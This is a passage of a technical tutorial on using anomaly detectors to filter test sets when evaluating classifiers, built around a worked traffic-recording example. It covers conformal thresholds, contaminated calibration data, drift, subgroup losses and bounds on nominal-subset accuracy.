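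They trace this to two kinds of evidence. Level is how strongly an image matches its best class, and sharpness is how far that class stands out from the others. Maximum concept matching (MCM), which compares an image with the class names, uses only sharpness. On a dataset of bird species, where level separates the inputs almost perfectly, MCM accepted 23% of the images that belonged to none of the classes, while a detector that uses level accepted 2%. On ImageNet, sharpness works better than level.

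In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) found a more serious failure, in which detectors reverse. They compared detectors on everyday photographs and on microscope images of tissue, using the same image network throughout. The table gives AUROC in percent for one dataset of each kind.

| Detector | Based on | Natural images | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Classifier confidence | 87.9 | 29.9 |
| Energy | All the classifier's raw scores | 98.5 | 43.6 |
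| MCM | Match with class names | 97.7 | 31.2 |
| Mahalanobis | Distance in feature space | 93.1 | 79.6 |

The first three score below 50 on tissue, so they tend to rate familiar tissue as more anomalous than unfamiliar tissue. An evaluator who picked Energy because it leads on photographs would do worse on tissue than one who flagged images at random.

The Mahalanobis detector worked here, but distance-based detectors can also fail. On another tissue dataset, none of the nine detectors Wisell and Sekeh tested scored above 54.2. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) treated each class of the image set CIFAR-10 in turn as the anomaly and scored it with three standard detectors, including nearest-neighbour distance on raw pixels. On average, AUROC fell below 50% for 43% of the classes, compared with 3% on Fashion-MNIST, a simpler set of clothing images. Ascárate and colleagues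 attribute the difference to overlap between classes, since 76% of an image's nearest neighbours belong to a different class in CIFAR-10, but only 24% do in Fashion-MNIST. Any distance-based detector will score an anomaly as normal if it lies in the middle of the normal data.

Wisell and Sekeh's remedy is to test each detector on a small labelled sample from the new domain and drop any that does no better than chance. With 50 labelled images, this removed four of the nine detectors. Their system also has three language-model agents, one of which chooses the detectors to run on each image. But random choices with the same weights did just as well (76.6 against 76.3), so most of the benefit comes from the labelled sample. Evaluators can make such a sample by adding the suspected fault to good inputs.

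Most of these results are about unfamiliar classes, but a cable fault leaves the class unchanged. *TASTE* (2026) includes tests on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, and reports that detection varies substantially between corruptions. Some benchmarks also rank detectors partly on how well they accept corrupted images, which is the wrong behaviour for this filter. For example, the "full-spectrum" tests used in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) count corrupted images as normal.

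### Keeping the detector independent of the classifiers

Another drawback of confidence scores such as MSP is that filtering with them raises the classifier's measured accuracy even when the test set contains no faults. Suppose the cable never came loose and the depot has only its 1,600 good recordings. Classifier A is right on 1,520 of them, or 95%. The evaluator removes the 80 recordings on which A is least confident, including 32 that A got wrong. A is right on 1,472 of the remaining 1,520, or 96.8%. A detector whose choices were unrelated to A's mistakes would have removed about four of A's 80 errors and left its accuracy at 95%.

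The observed-subset identity gives the size of the rise:

nominal-subset accuracy − whole-set accuracy = r/(1 − r) · (whole-set accuracy − flagged-subset accuracy)

A confidence filter makes the last bracket as large as it can.

Filtering by a classifier's own confidence also distorts comparisons between classifiers. Classifier B is right on 1,400 of the good recordings. If it is wrong on 64 of its own 80 least confident ones, the same procedure raises its accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1%, and A's lead shrinks from 7.5 points to 5.8. B gains more because its confidence is a better guide to its errors, and the two scores now come from different recordings. Using A's confidence to filter for both would put them on the same recordings, but those would be the ones that are easy for A. A fair comparison therefore needs one fixed split, made without any of the competing classifiers.

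Evidence from benchmark design supports this rule, although the filters there do the opposite and remove examples that models find easy. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that filtering a test set with one model changed the ranking of the others, and could be unfairly hard on models built from the same pretrained network as the filtering model. Part of the reordering may be noise, because on two of the sets all the models scored between roughly 35% and 45%, close enough that a few answers could change a rank.

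In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) studied benchmarks that keep only the questions that few models on a panel can solve. Being on the panel can lower a model's score but never raise it, compared with having an outside model in its place. On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, when half the panel came from one line of models, other models from that line were also at a small disadvantage, even though they weren't on the panel. This is a reason to be wary of an anomaly detector that shares a pretrained network with one of the classifiers being compared.

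Even an independent detector may flag faint recordings of distant vehicles, and removing them raises every classifier's accuracy. The rule stops the filter from being tailored to one competitor, but it doesn't make the nominal subset a fair sample of nominal inputs.

There is also a good case for using the model's own score when the detector will be deployed with that model. Suppose the gate system passes doubtful recordings to the clerk and handles the rest itself. The depot then wants few mistakes among the recordings the system keeps, and it doesn't matter whether the others were faulty or just difficult. Paplhám and colleagues show that detecting inputs from another distribution and deciding when to abstain call for different scores. The likelihood ratio is best for detection, and it doesn't involve the classifier's errors. The best score for deciding when to abstain is the classifier's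 expected loss on that input. Franc and colleagues prove that a system that does both has to trade one off against the other.

In that setting, each classifier and its detector form one system, and a fair comparison requires the systems to keep the same share of recordings. The 96.8% above would then be a valid measure of A's accuracy on the 95% of recordings that it handles alone, but it still wouldn't be A's accuracy on nominal inputs.

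### LibriSpeech's "clean" speakers

LibriSpeech, a well-known speech dataset, shows what can happen when a model's errors are used to measure data quality. It contains about 1,000 hours of audiobook readings by volunteers, divided into "clean" and "other". In *Librispeech*, Panayotov, Chen and colleagues (2015) describe how they made the split. They trained a speech recogniser on readings from the *Wall Street Journal*, ran it on the audiobooks and ranked the speakers by its word error rate. They then divided the list roughly in the middle and called the half with lower error rates "clean", although the name suggests better recording quality.

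LibriSpeech's clean training data was meant to have, on average, better recordings and accents closer to US English. The error rate used to separate speakers reflects both recording quality and accent, so a Scottish reader with an excellent microphone could end up in "other", and an American with a humming computer in "clean". For the "other" test set, harder speakers were deliberately chosen from the third quarter of a list sorted by difficulty. OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech ASR corpus*, the official download page, describes the "other" development set as "more challenging", which is a better description than "noisy".

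Zen, Dang and colleagues (2019), in *LibriTTS*, later measured the noise directly when they rebuilt the corpus for speech synthesis. From the larger of the two clean training sets, they discarded 65,718 of 262,107 sentences because the speech was less than 20 decibels above the noise. Other checks also removed many sentences, and 36% of those that passed these checks failed on noise. That is a large share for a set labelled clean, although the threshold is strict because speech synthesis needs very good sound.

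The LibriSpeech split follows part of the rule because it is fixed and everyone can test on the same speakers. But it reflects what one recogniser transcribed poorly in 2015, so a newer system with similar weaknesses will score well on "clean". Hugging Face's *What data is included in each split?* discusses another speech corpus with this kind of split, in which "dirty" audio is audio whose text differs more from a pretrained model's transcript.

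### Faults in the reference data

All of this assumes that the reference data are normal. Suppose that in the worked example the cable was already loose in the first weeks at the depot, and the reference recordings include two crackling ones, at (3, 7) and (4, 8). The crackling test recording at (3, 8) now has two neighbours at a distance of 1, so its score drops from 5.1 to 1.0. It looks more normal than the ordinary car, which still scores 1.4. The fire engine is still flagged, because only faults of the same kind as those in the reference data become harder to detect.

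A larger k helps if the reference data contains few faults. With k = 3, the crackle's score goes back up to 5.0, but a third crackling reference recording nearby would hide it again. Sricharan and Hero expect the sum of the distances to several neighbours to be less sensitive to such outliers than a single distance, although their simulation used only the fifth-nearest neighbour.

Faults in the calibration data cause a different problem, because they tend to have high scores and so raise the threshold. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) found on nine datasets that the higher threshold usually makes a detector too cautious, so it flags fewer good inputs than intended but also misses more faults. (They call the calibration data "reference" data.) By their bound, if 50 of 1,000 calibration inputs are faulty and all 50 score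 higher than every good one, a detector set to a 5% false-alarm rate will have an actual rate of about 0.1%.

Bashari and colleagues warn that deleting the inputs with the highest scores also removes good but unusual ones, which makes the detector flag too many good inputs later. They suggest having a person check a limited number of the highest-scoring inputs, for example 50, and remove only the faulty ones. At the depot, the clerk could listen to the 50 highest-scoring recordings, discard the crackling ones and keep the one of the fire engine. The same check makes sense for the reference data.

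If nobody can check, the options are weaker. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, note that existing methods for training on contaminated data usually need to know the contamination share, which is rarely available. Their own method leaves the trained detector alone and adds a second opinion to its score:

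adjusted normality score = original normality score + T(x)/β

T(x) is higher for inputs that are normal according to some other source of evidence, and β controls how much T(x) counts. The evidence can come from a general image model, a classical detector or knowledge of the domain, such as a simple meter for crackle. It helps only if it favours inputs that are actually normal. In their toy example, the evidence is the local outlier factor, which identifies points whose surroundings are sparser than those of their neighbours, and they compute it on the test inputs themselves. That would be risky at the depot, where 400 similar crackling recordings could form a dense group and pass as normal.

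## Setting the threshold at a fixed false-alarm rate

An anomaly score only puts inputs in order. To turn it into a filter, the evaluator needs a threshold, and this comes from the calibration data, good inputs that played no part in building the detector. The steps are:

1. Finish the detector, then score every calibration input with it.
2. Sort the calibration scores and find the value that a fraction α of good inputs should exceed.
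3. Freeze the detector and this threshold.
4. Score the test set and flag every input above the threshold.

Suppose the depot has 200 calibration recordings and wants a false-alarm rate of 5%. The tenth-largest calibration score is 3.0, so the threshold is 3.0.

An error of one rank in the threshold matters when there are few calibration inputs. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, use the simplest rule, which lets at most a fraction α of the calibration scores reach the threshold. Their formula takes the highest such threshold, which would flag nothing, but they presumably mean the lowest. With α = 5% and 200 recordings, ten scores may reach the threshold, so it can be just above the eleventh-largest. A new good recording is equally likely to have any of the 201 ranks when added to the calibration set,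 and it exceeds that eleventh-largest score if it ranks in the top 11. The average false-alarm rate is therefore 11/201, or 5.5%. With 20 calibration recordings, the same rule gives 2/21, or 9.5%.

### The conformal p-value

Counting the test input itself in the ranking removes this error. The conformal p-value of a test input is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as its own) / (n + 1)

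where n is the number of calibration inputs. The filter flags inputs with p ≤ α. For 200 recordings and α = 5%, this means flagging whatever scores above the tenth-largest calibration score, and the average false-alarm rate is 10/201, just under 5%. The three test recordings scored by hand earlier might come out like this:

| Test recording | Score | Calibration scores at least as large | p-value |
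|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 1.4 | 70 | 71/201 = 35% |
| Vintage fire engine | 5.0 | 2 | 3/201 = 1.5% |
| Car with crackle | 5.1 | 1 | 2/201 = 1.0% |

The fire engine recording's p-value means that about 1.5% of good recordings would score at least as high. It isn't the probability that the recording is intact, which also depends on how many test recordings are faulty and how the faulty ones score.

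Bashari and colleagues restate the standard guarantee that a good test input gets a p-value of α or less with probability at most α and, if no scores tie, at least α − 1/(n + 1). This holds for any detector, because the argument uses only the ranking of the scores. The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the detector catches bad inputs. For example, at α = 0.05, a detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy it while flagging 5% of the good recordings and 5% of the crackling ones.

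The chosen false-alarm rate can be relied on only if the calibration inputs are all good and nobody has tuned the detector on them. The calibration inputs and the good test inputs must also be independent draws from the same distribution, a condition that real data often violate.

### One calibration set, one realised rate

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the evaluator might have collected. As Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out, this may not satisfy someone who has only one. If scores don't tie, the realised false-alarm rate for a given calibration set follows a known distribution:

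realised rate ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ = (n + 1)·α, rounded down

Here ℓ is the rank of the threshold score, counted from the top. With 200 calibration inputs and α = 5%, the distribution is Beta(10, 191), with a mean of 5.0% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The realised rate has a 90% chance of lying between 2.7% and 7.7%. With 2,000 calibration inputs, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points.

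A larger test set doesn't help, because the same threshold applies to every test input. Of the depot's 1,600 good test recordings, the filter flags 80 on average. The margin around that average is 26 recordings either way with 200 calibration recordings, and 12 with 2,000. Even a perfectly placed threshold would leave a margin of about 9.

The spread relative to α is roughly proportional to 1/√(n·α), so low rates are harder to achieve precisely. Bates and colleagues note that a filter set to a 1% false-alarm rate can quite possibly exceed 1.5%, even with 1,600 calibration inputs. By the formula, the chance of this is about 3%.

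An evaluator who needs an upper limit on the false-alarm rate can use a higher threshold. With 200 calibration recordings, flagging only recordings that score above the sixth-largest calibration score keeps the actual false-alarm rate under 5% for 94% of calibration sets. The average false-alarm rate then drops to 3%, and the filter misses more faults.

### Rates that are too low to reach

With n calibration inputs, no conformal p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1). A false-alarm rate of 5% therefore needs at least 19 calibration inputs, and a rate of 1% needs at least 99. With fewer, the filter never flags anything. Bashari and colleagues had this problem when they drew 50 images at random, calibrated on the clean ones, and set the target rate to 1%. Across six image datasets, the detector raised no false alarms and found no outliers.

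Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, studied factory inspection systems that have only a few normal images of each product. The smallest attainable false-alarm rate is 20% with four images and 11.1% with eight. When they set α to 1%, 5% or 10%, all below these minimums, the detector raised no alarms, which a reader could mistake for excellent control of false alarms. With eight images and α = 20%, the filter's actual false-alarm rate is 11.1%, because the next possible p-value is 22.2%.

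The relevant count also depends on where the threshold will apply. If an inspector calibrates on several products and uses the threshold on a new one, the relevant count is the number of products, not the number of images. Thai and Nguyen show that, without further assumptions, 95% confidence that a new product's false-alarm rate is below 20% requires at least 14 calibration products, even if none of them produces a false alarm. The minimum rises to 29 products for a rate below 10% and 59 for a rate below 5%. (Each minimum is the smallest m for which (1 − α)ᵐ is at most 5%, where α is the bound on the false-alarm rate.) Likewise, if a company wants one threshold for all its depots, the relevant count is the number of depots.

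### When the good inputs have changed

Suppose the calibration recordings were made in a dry summer and the test recordings in a wet autumn. Tyres hiss on wet roads, so intact recordings get higher anomaly scores and the filter flags more than 5% of them.

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured such drift in 96 settings with image, text and document data. At a target false-alarm rate of α = 10%, detectors flagged 19.4% of good test inputs when thresholds were set on training data, and 10.0% when they were set on held-out good test inputs. Correcting for a shift in the features' averages closed none of the gap, because their spread had changed. Correcting both average and spread closed about 75% of it using the true values, but only about 38% using values estimated from the incoming data.

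Drift doesn't always raise the false-alarm rate. Thai and Nguyen added slight noise to test images and counted noisy images of intact products as normal. With four calibration images and α = 20%, the false-alarm rate was 34.1% on MVTec and 13.3% on VisA, two collections of industrial images.

It may be impossible to tell from the test scores alone whether inputs have drifted or broken. If the depot's 400 faulty recordings scored exactly like the top 5% of good ones, the test set would have 480 high scorers, 80 good and 400 faulty. A wet autumn with 2,000 intact recordings could produce the same scores. To keep false alarms at 5% in that autumn, a filter could flag only 100 of the 480, so it would catch only 21% of the faults if the cable was loose. Balachandran proves that this limit, α/(π + α·(1 − π)), applies to any method that doesn't use labels showing which inputs are faulty. It is a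 worst case, since many faults look very different from unusual good inputs.

Labeling a few recordings avoids the problem. The clerk could listen to 250 recordings chosen at random from the test period, use the 200 or so intact ones for calibration, and remove all 250 from the test set. Choosing the recordings by their scores instead would distort the threshold.

### Groups that lose more than their share

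A filter can flag 5% of good inputs overall and still remove nearly all of one group. *Uniform Calibration of Anomaly Detectors with Multiple Sub-Classes for Robust Performance* (Keevers, 2020) gives an example in which 97% of normal points cluster around 0 and 3% around 8. A detector that flags the sparsest 5% may flag nearly every point in the small cluster.

At the depot, the small cluster could be 48 electric trucks among the 1,600 good recordings. If the filter flags all 48 and 32 other vehicles, its false-alarm rate is 5%, but the nominal subset contains no electric trucks. The rate also depends on the mix of traffic. If electric trucks grew to 10% of good recordings, the same threshold would flag about 12% of all good recordings. In one of Keevers's simulations, a change in the mix of two groups raised the false-alarm rate to more than twice the intended rate.

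Keevers solves this by building a detector for each group, setting each one's threshold at α, and flagging an input only if every detector flags it. No group then loses more than a fraction α of its good inputs, whatever the mix. But this lowers the detection rate, because a faulty input passes if it resembles any one group. Keevers tried this on handwritten digits with one detector per digit, then tested whether the other nine detectors would flag each digit when its own was left out. In the better of two versions, they flagged 91% of the 2s but only 1% of the 1s.

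If the test set records each input's group, a simpler option is to compare the input with calibration inputs from the same group. The depot's labels distinguish cars from trucks, so the depot could set one threshold for each. Each group then needs its own calibration set, with at least 19 recordings for a 5% false-alarm rate.

### Overlapping footstep segments

In the footstep study, Xie and colleagues set GEM's threshold on the training data by leaving out one segment at a time, although neighbouring segments overlap by 75%. They don't explain how they set the threshold for filtering the test set. If they used the same rule, the filter probably flagged more than 5% of the good test segments.

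When segment 10 of one subject is left out, segments 9 and 11 remain, and each shares 75% of its sound. Segments 8 and 12 share half, and segments 7 and 13 a quarter. Since the researchers kept only the strongest 1.5 seconds of each segment, adjacent segments may even yield the same sound. GEM used the ten nearest neighbours, all of which could come from the subject's other 23 segments. Held-out training segments therefore get low scores, which makes the threshold low. A new subject has no segments in the training data, so even a perfect recording has only other people's footsteps as neighbours and gets a higher score.

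Faults in the training data would have pushed the threshold up, and the published figures don't show which effect was larger.

When inputs don't overlap, leave-one-out can instead set the threshold slightly too high. Thai and Nguyen scored each of four calibration images against the other three but scored test images against all four, which made the calibration images look slightly more anomalous. When they scored both against three images, the false-alarm rate on unaltered MVTec images rose from 21.2% to 25.7%.

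For footsteps, the remedy is to hold out all 24 segments of a subject at once. That also makes it clear how little calibration data there is. If the 1,200 training segments were independent, the realised rate would have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If each of the 50 training subjects had 24 identical segments, there would be only 50 independent inputs, and the standard deviation would be 2.7 points around a mean of 3.9%. The truth lies somewhere between. (The same grouping affects the standard errors of the accuracies.)

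In *LLmFPCA-detect*, Dubey, Guha and colleagues (2025) screen people's dated texts in overlapping time windows. They calibrate with the highest window score from each reference subject and compare every test window with these maxima. The chance of flagging at least one window of an anomaly-free subject is then at most α. When they instead compared each window with the same window in the reference subjects, they flagged at least one window for about one in five anomaly-free subjects.

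Xie and colleagues could have used 30 training subjects as reference data and 20 for calibration, just enough for a 5% rate by this method. But α would then limit the share of good subjects with at least one flagged segment. To be flagged, a faulty segment would have to score higher than every segment from the 20 calibration subjects, so the filter would miss many more faults.

### Calibration data trimmed by score

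Deleting suspicious calibration inputs breaks the guarantee. Suppose the depot's 200 calibration recordings are all good, and the evaluator deletes the ten with the highest scores. The new threshold is the ninth-largest of the remaining 190 scores, which is the nineteenth-largest of the original 200. The average false-alarm rate becomes 19/201, or 9.5%.

Deleting as many inputs as there are faulty ones doesn't solve this unless the detector ranks every faulty input above every good one. Bashari and colleagues contaminated their calibration data and then deleted exactly that many of the highest-scoring inputs. The table gives the realised false-alarm rates for α = 1%, averaged over six image datasets. For the last row, they removed only the confirmed outliers among the 50 highest-scoring inputs.

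| Treatment of calibration data | 1% contaminated | 3% contaminated | 5% contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the faults in | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Delete the top scores | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Delete only confirmed faults | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, describes trimming as "conditioning rather than purification". After trimming, the conformal guarantee applies to new inputs from the distribution of those that pass the cut, which excludes some good test inputs.

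Wang studies a related problem in which one score decides what to trim and another sets the threshold. Trimming can help there if it removes faulty inputs much more often than good ones and, among good inputs, has nothing to do with the score that sets the threshold. If trimming keeps a fraction p_c of good inputs and p_d of faulty ones, a contamination share of ε becomes

ε·p_d / ((1 − ε)·p_c + ε·p_d)

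At the depot, the evaluator could discard calibration recordings from days with a loose cable listed in the maintenance log. If this removes 80% of the crackling recordings and 5% of the good ones, contamination falls from 5% to 1.1%. The remaining good recordings should still be typical if traffic on the discarded days was ordinary. Trimming by the detector's own score can't leave a typical set of good recordings.

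### Choosing α

A higher α catches more faults but removes more good inputs. When Thai and Nguyen calibrated on pooled images of other products in MVTec, the detector caught 40% of defects at α = 5%, 57% at 10% and 75% at 20%. The actual false-alarm rates were 7.5%, 13.1% and 24.2%.

For the depot, the three usual choices compare as follows:

| α | Good test recordings flagged, on average | Standard deviation of the rate, 200 calibration recordings | Standard deviation, 2,000 calibration recordings | Smallest possible calibration set |
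|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 0.7 points | 0.2 points | 99 |
| 5% | 80 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points | 19 |
| 10% | 160 | 2.1 points | 0.7 points | 9 |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the filter keeps nearly all the good recordings, including the fire engine, whose p-value is 1.5%. But a fault has to score very high to be caught, and a few undetected faults in the calibration data can raise the threshold a lot because their scores rank at the top. With 5% contamination, Bashari and colleagues measured a realised false-alarm rate of 0.4% for a target of 1%, and 1.5% for a target of 3%.

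At a 10% false-alarm rate, the filter catches more of the crackle but also removes the 160 good recordings with the highest anomaly scores, so accuracy on the rest may be measured on an easier task. The detection rate and the contamination share also affect how much each choice of false-alarm rate changes the nominal subset.

Raghuram and colleagues mention a 1% false-alarm rate as typical for a deployed detector, where every false alarm can reject a legitimate input. In an evaluation, false alarms only remove some test data, so 5% is a reasonable default if there are enough calibration inputs.

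The evaluator should fix the main α before seeing any accuracies, since trying several and reporting one would let them pick the value that favours a particular classifier. Results at 1%, 5% and 10% are still worth reporting. With 200 calibration recordings, this only requires using the second-, tenth- and twentieth-largest scores as thresholds. If classifier A leads at all three, its lead doesn't depend on the choice of α. If it leads only at 10%, the evaluator should check whether the extra recordings removed were faulty or just unusual.

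## What ends up in the nominal and flagged subsets

Setting the threshold fixes how many good inputs the filter removes on average, but the number of bad inputs it lets through depends on the contamination share π and the detection rate d, and the evaluator usually knows neither.

Suppose the depot collects a new test set of 10,000 recordings, with crackle in 10% of them. The detector flags 5% of the good recordings and 80% of the crackling ones.

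| | Accepted (nominal subset) | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 8,550 | 450 | 9,000 |
| Corrupted | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Total | 8,750 | 1,250 | 10,000 |

The filter cut the share of corrupted recordings from 10% to 2.3% (200 of 8,750). But 36% of the recordings it removed were clean (450 of 1,250), because the 5% false-positive rate is a share of the clean recordings, not the flagged ones.

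In general, with r for the flagged share of the whole set:

- r = (1 − π)·α + π·d
- corrupted share of the nominal subset: ε = π·(1 − d) / (1 − r)
- nominal share of the flagged subset: φ = (1 − π)·α / r

### When filtering is unrelated to difficulty

Suppose a new classifier, C, is right on 92% of good recordings and 55% of crackling ones. Suppose also that, within each of these groups, the filter's choices have nothing to do with whether C is right. Then C scores:

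- nominal subset: (8,550 × 92% + 200 × 55%) / 8,750 = 91.2%
- flagged subset: (450 × 92% + 800 × 55%) / 1,250 = 68.3%
- whole set: 88.3%

C is 37 points worse on crackle than on clean sound, but the two subsets differ by only 23 points, because each contains some of the other kind. The measured gap is (1 − ε − φ)·(a₀ − a₁), where a₀ and a₁ are the accuracies on nominal and corrupted inputs. It therefore changes with the test set even if the classifier stays the same:

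| π | d | Flagged share r | Corrupted share of nominal subset | Nominal share of flagged subset | Measured gap for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5.8% | 0.2% | 86% | 5 points |
| 10% | 80% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 36% | 23 points |
| 30% | 80% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 13% | 29 points |
| 10% | 20% | 6.5% | 8.6% | 69% | 8 points |

A small gap can mean that the classifier copes well with the fault, that the test set had little corruption, or that the detector missed most of it. If only 1% of recordings crackle, about six in seven flagged recordings are good, so accuracy on them is a poor measure of how C handles faults.

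### When the filter favours easy inputs

Unusual inputs are often hard inputs too, as with the faint recordings of distant vehicles. Among the crackling recordings, a slight crackle is easier to miss and easier to hear an engine through. The filter then keeps the easier recordings of both kinds:

| | Number | C's accuracy, filter unrelated to difficulty | C's accuracy, filter favours easy inputs |
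|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, accepted | 8,550 | 92% | 92.8% |
| Nominal, flagged | 450 | 92% | 76.8% |
| Corrupted, accepted | 200 | 55% | 80% |
| Corrupted, flagged | 800 | 55% | 48.75% |
| **Nominal subset** | 8,750 | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| **Flagged subset** | 1,250 | 68.3% | 58.8% |
| **Whole set** | 10,000 | 88.3% | 88.3% |

C hasn't changed. It is still right on 92% of all good recordings and 55% of all crackling ones. But its accuracy on the nominal subset, which was 0.8 points too low as an estimate of a₀, is now 0.5 points too high. Two errors pull in opposite directions:

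nominal-subset accuracy − a₀ = (1 − ε)·α·(u − w) − ε·(a₀ − v)

Here u is the accuracy on accepted nominal inputs, w on flagged nominal inputs, and v on accepted corrupted inputs. Filtering out nominal recordings that are hard to classify raises the reported accuracy by 0.8 points, and keeping some crackling recordings lowers it by 0.3.

Even an evaluator who knew π, α and d exactly couldn't tell from the results which situation applied. A classifier that is right on 93.8% of good recordings and 39.2% of crackling ones would also score 92.5% and 58.8% if the filter's decisions were unrelated to difficulty. An evaluator who assumed such a filter would underestimate C's accuracy on crackling recordings by 16 points.

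Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured how strongly detectors pick out a classifier's mistakes on clean images. They ran 21 detectors on one image network trained in 56 different ways. For three detectors, they report the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones, where 50% means the anomaly score is unrelated to mistakes. The last two columns below convert this into accuracies for a classifier with a₀ = 92% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The conversion assumes the anomaly scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

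| Detector | AUROC, wrong against right | Accuracy on flagged nominal inputs | Accuracy on accepted nominal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP (classifier confidence) | 84.75% | 49% | 94.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.15% | 82% | 92.5% |
| GRAM | 50.03% | 92% | 92.0% |

GRAM uses statistics from the network's early layers as well as its late ones, and its scores hardly depend on whether the classifier is right. This doesn't weaken its detection. Its AUROC for separating clean images from outside ones was about 89.7%, whether the classifier had labeled the clean images correctly or not. MSP's AUROC fell from 90.7% on correctly classified images to 67.7% on misclassified ones.

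All three detectors use information from the network whose mistakes they were tested on. A fair comparison requires a separately built detector, which may be less sensitive to any one classifier's errors.

Some rankings of detectors favour those that reject inputs the classifier gets wrong, which is the wrong behaviour for this purpose. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compares MSP with GradNorm, a detector based on the network's gradients, by how many outside images each accepts. MSP was 27.54% worse when all the clean test images counted as normal, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did. The paper argues that a detector should reject whatever the model can't recognise. That makes sense for a system in use, but an evaluator needs to keep the good inputs that a classifier gets wrong, because those errors bring a₀ below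 100%. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) treats detecting unusual inputs and detecting the model's errors as distinct problems, because a model can be right about unusual inputs and wrong about ordinary ones.

### Rare inputs and small groups

The filter can remove a disproportionate share of small groups of legitimate inputs, such as the depot's electric trucks. *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) examines training sets in which some classes have far fewer examples than others. Existing detectors did much worse after such training. The paper attributes this to difficulty distinguishing rare-class inputs from out-of-distribution ones, which leads detectors to flag rare classes by mistake more often. Its method trains the network to separate the two, but lowered the false positive rate by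 only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points compared with the best earlier method.

In *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025) describe high false positive rates and low accuracy on rare classes as common with long-tailed data. Together, these problems inflate the score on the nominal subset, because the filter tends to remove examples of the classes the classifier gets wrong most often.

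Suppose 180 of the depot's 9,000 good recordings are of electric trucks, and 150 of those are among the filter's 450 false alarms. Electric trucks then fall from 2% of the good recordings to 0.35% of the accepted ones. Getting every electric truck wrong instead of right would lower a classifier's accuracy by 2 points on all good recordings, but by only about a third of a point on the accepted ones. A separate score for electric trucks wouldn't solve this, because the filter accepts only 30 of them, and those are probably the ones that sound most like other vehicles.

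Sometimes the fault itself affects one group more than others. *Assessing Electrocardiogram and Respiratory Signal Quality of a Wearable Device (SensEcho)* describes 1,144 cases from a wearable heart and breathing monitor, sorted into three levels of signal quality. The share of women was higher in the medium and worst levels than in the best one, possibly because of the hardware. If those signals are poor, even a perfect filter would leave women underrepresented in the remaining data by removing them.

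*Identification of Transient Noise to Reduce False Detections* discusses an earlier study of heart recordings from intensive care, in which Behar and colleagues concluded that signal quality checks should be specific to each heart rhythm. A detector that learned from regular heartbeats might otherwise mistake an irregular one for noise. When they tested their check, however, they left out segments with transient noise, because the people labelling them would probably have disagreed. This may have made the check look more reliable than it would be in practice.

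### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator who doesn't know how the filter relates to difficulty can still work out how far off the nominal-subset accuracy could be. The economists Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, developed this approach for data containing errors and applied it to US household incomes. They argue that if the data only confine a quantity to a range, it is more natural to estimate the range than a single value. (The published version is *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995).)

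Their method requires an upper limit on the share of bad data. Suppose at most a share ε of the nominal subset is corrupted, and the classifier's accuracy on the subset is A. At one extreme the classifier is right on every corrupted input, and at the other it is wrong on every one. The accuracy on the subset's clean inputs must therefore lie between

(A − ε)/(1 − ε) and A/(1 − ε)

or between 0 and 100% where these formulas go beyond that range.

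When the filter is unrelated to difficulty, C is right on 7,976 of the 8,750 accepted recordings. Of those 8,750, 200 crackle and 8,550 are clean. If C got all 200 crackling recordings right, it got 7,776 of the clean ones right, or 90.9%. If it got all 200 wrong, it got 7,976 of the clean ones right, or 93.3%.

Missed corruption can lower a high score much more than it can inflate it. For a classifier with a high score, the lower bound falls slowly as ε grows. If 10% of the nominal subset were corrupted, C's accuracy on the clean inputs would still be at least 90.2%. The upper bound rises much faster and reaches 100% once ε is 8.8%.

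Good recordings that the filter removed are a greater concern. To bound C's accuracy on all 9,000 good recordings, the 450 wrongly flagged ones must be allowed any accuracy from 0 to 100%:

- lower bound: 7,776 / 9,000 = 86.4%
- upper bound: (7,976 + 450) / 9,000 = 93.6%

C's score on the flagged subset raises the lower bound slightly, to 87.0%. C is right on 854 flagged recordings, and at most 800 of those crackle, so it must be right on at least 54 of the good ones.

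Without the filter, an evaluator who knew that π was 10% could apply the same bounds to the whole set and get 87.0% to 98.1%. The filter therefore lowers the upper bound by 4.5 points and does not change the lower bound.

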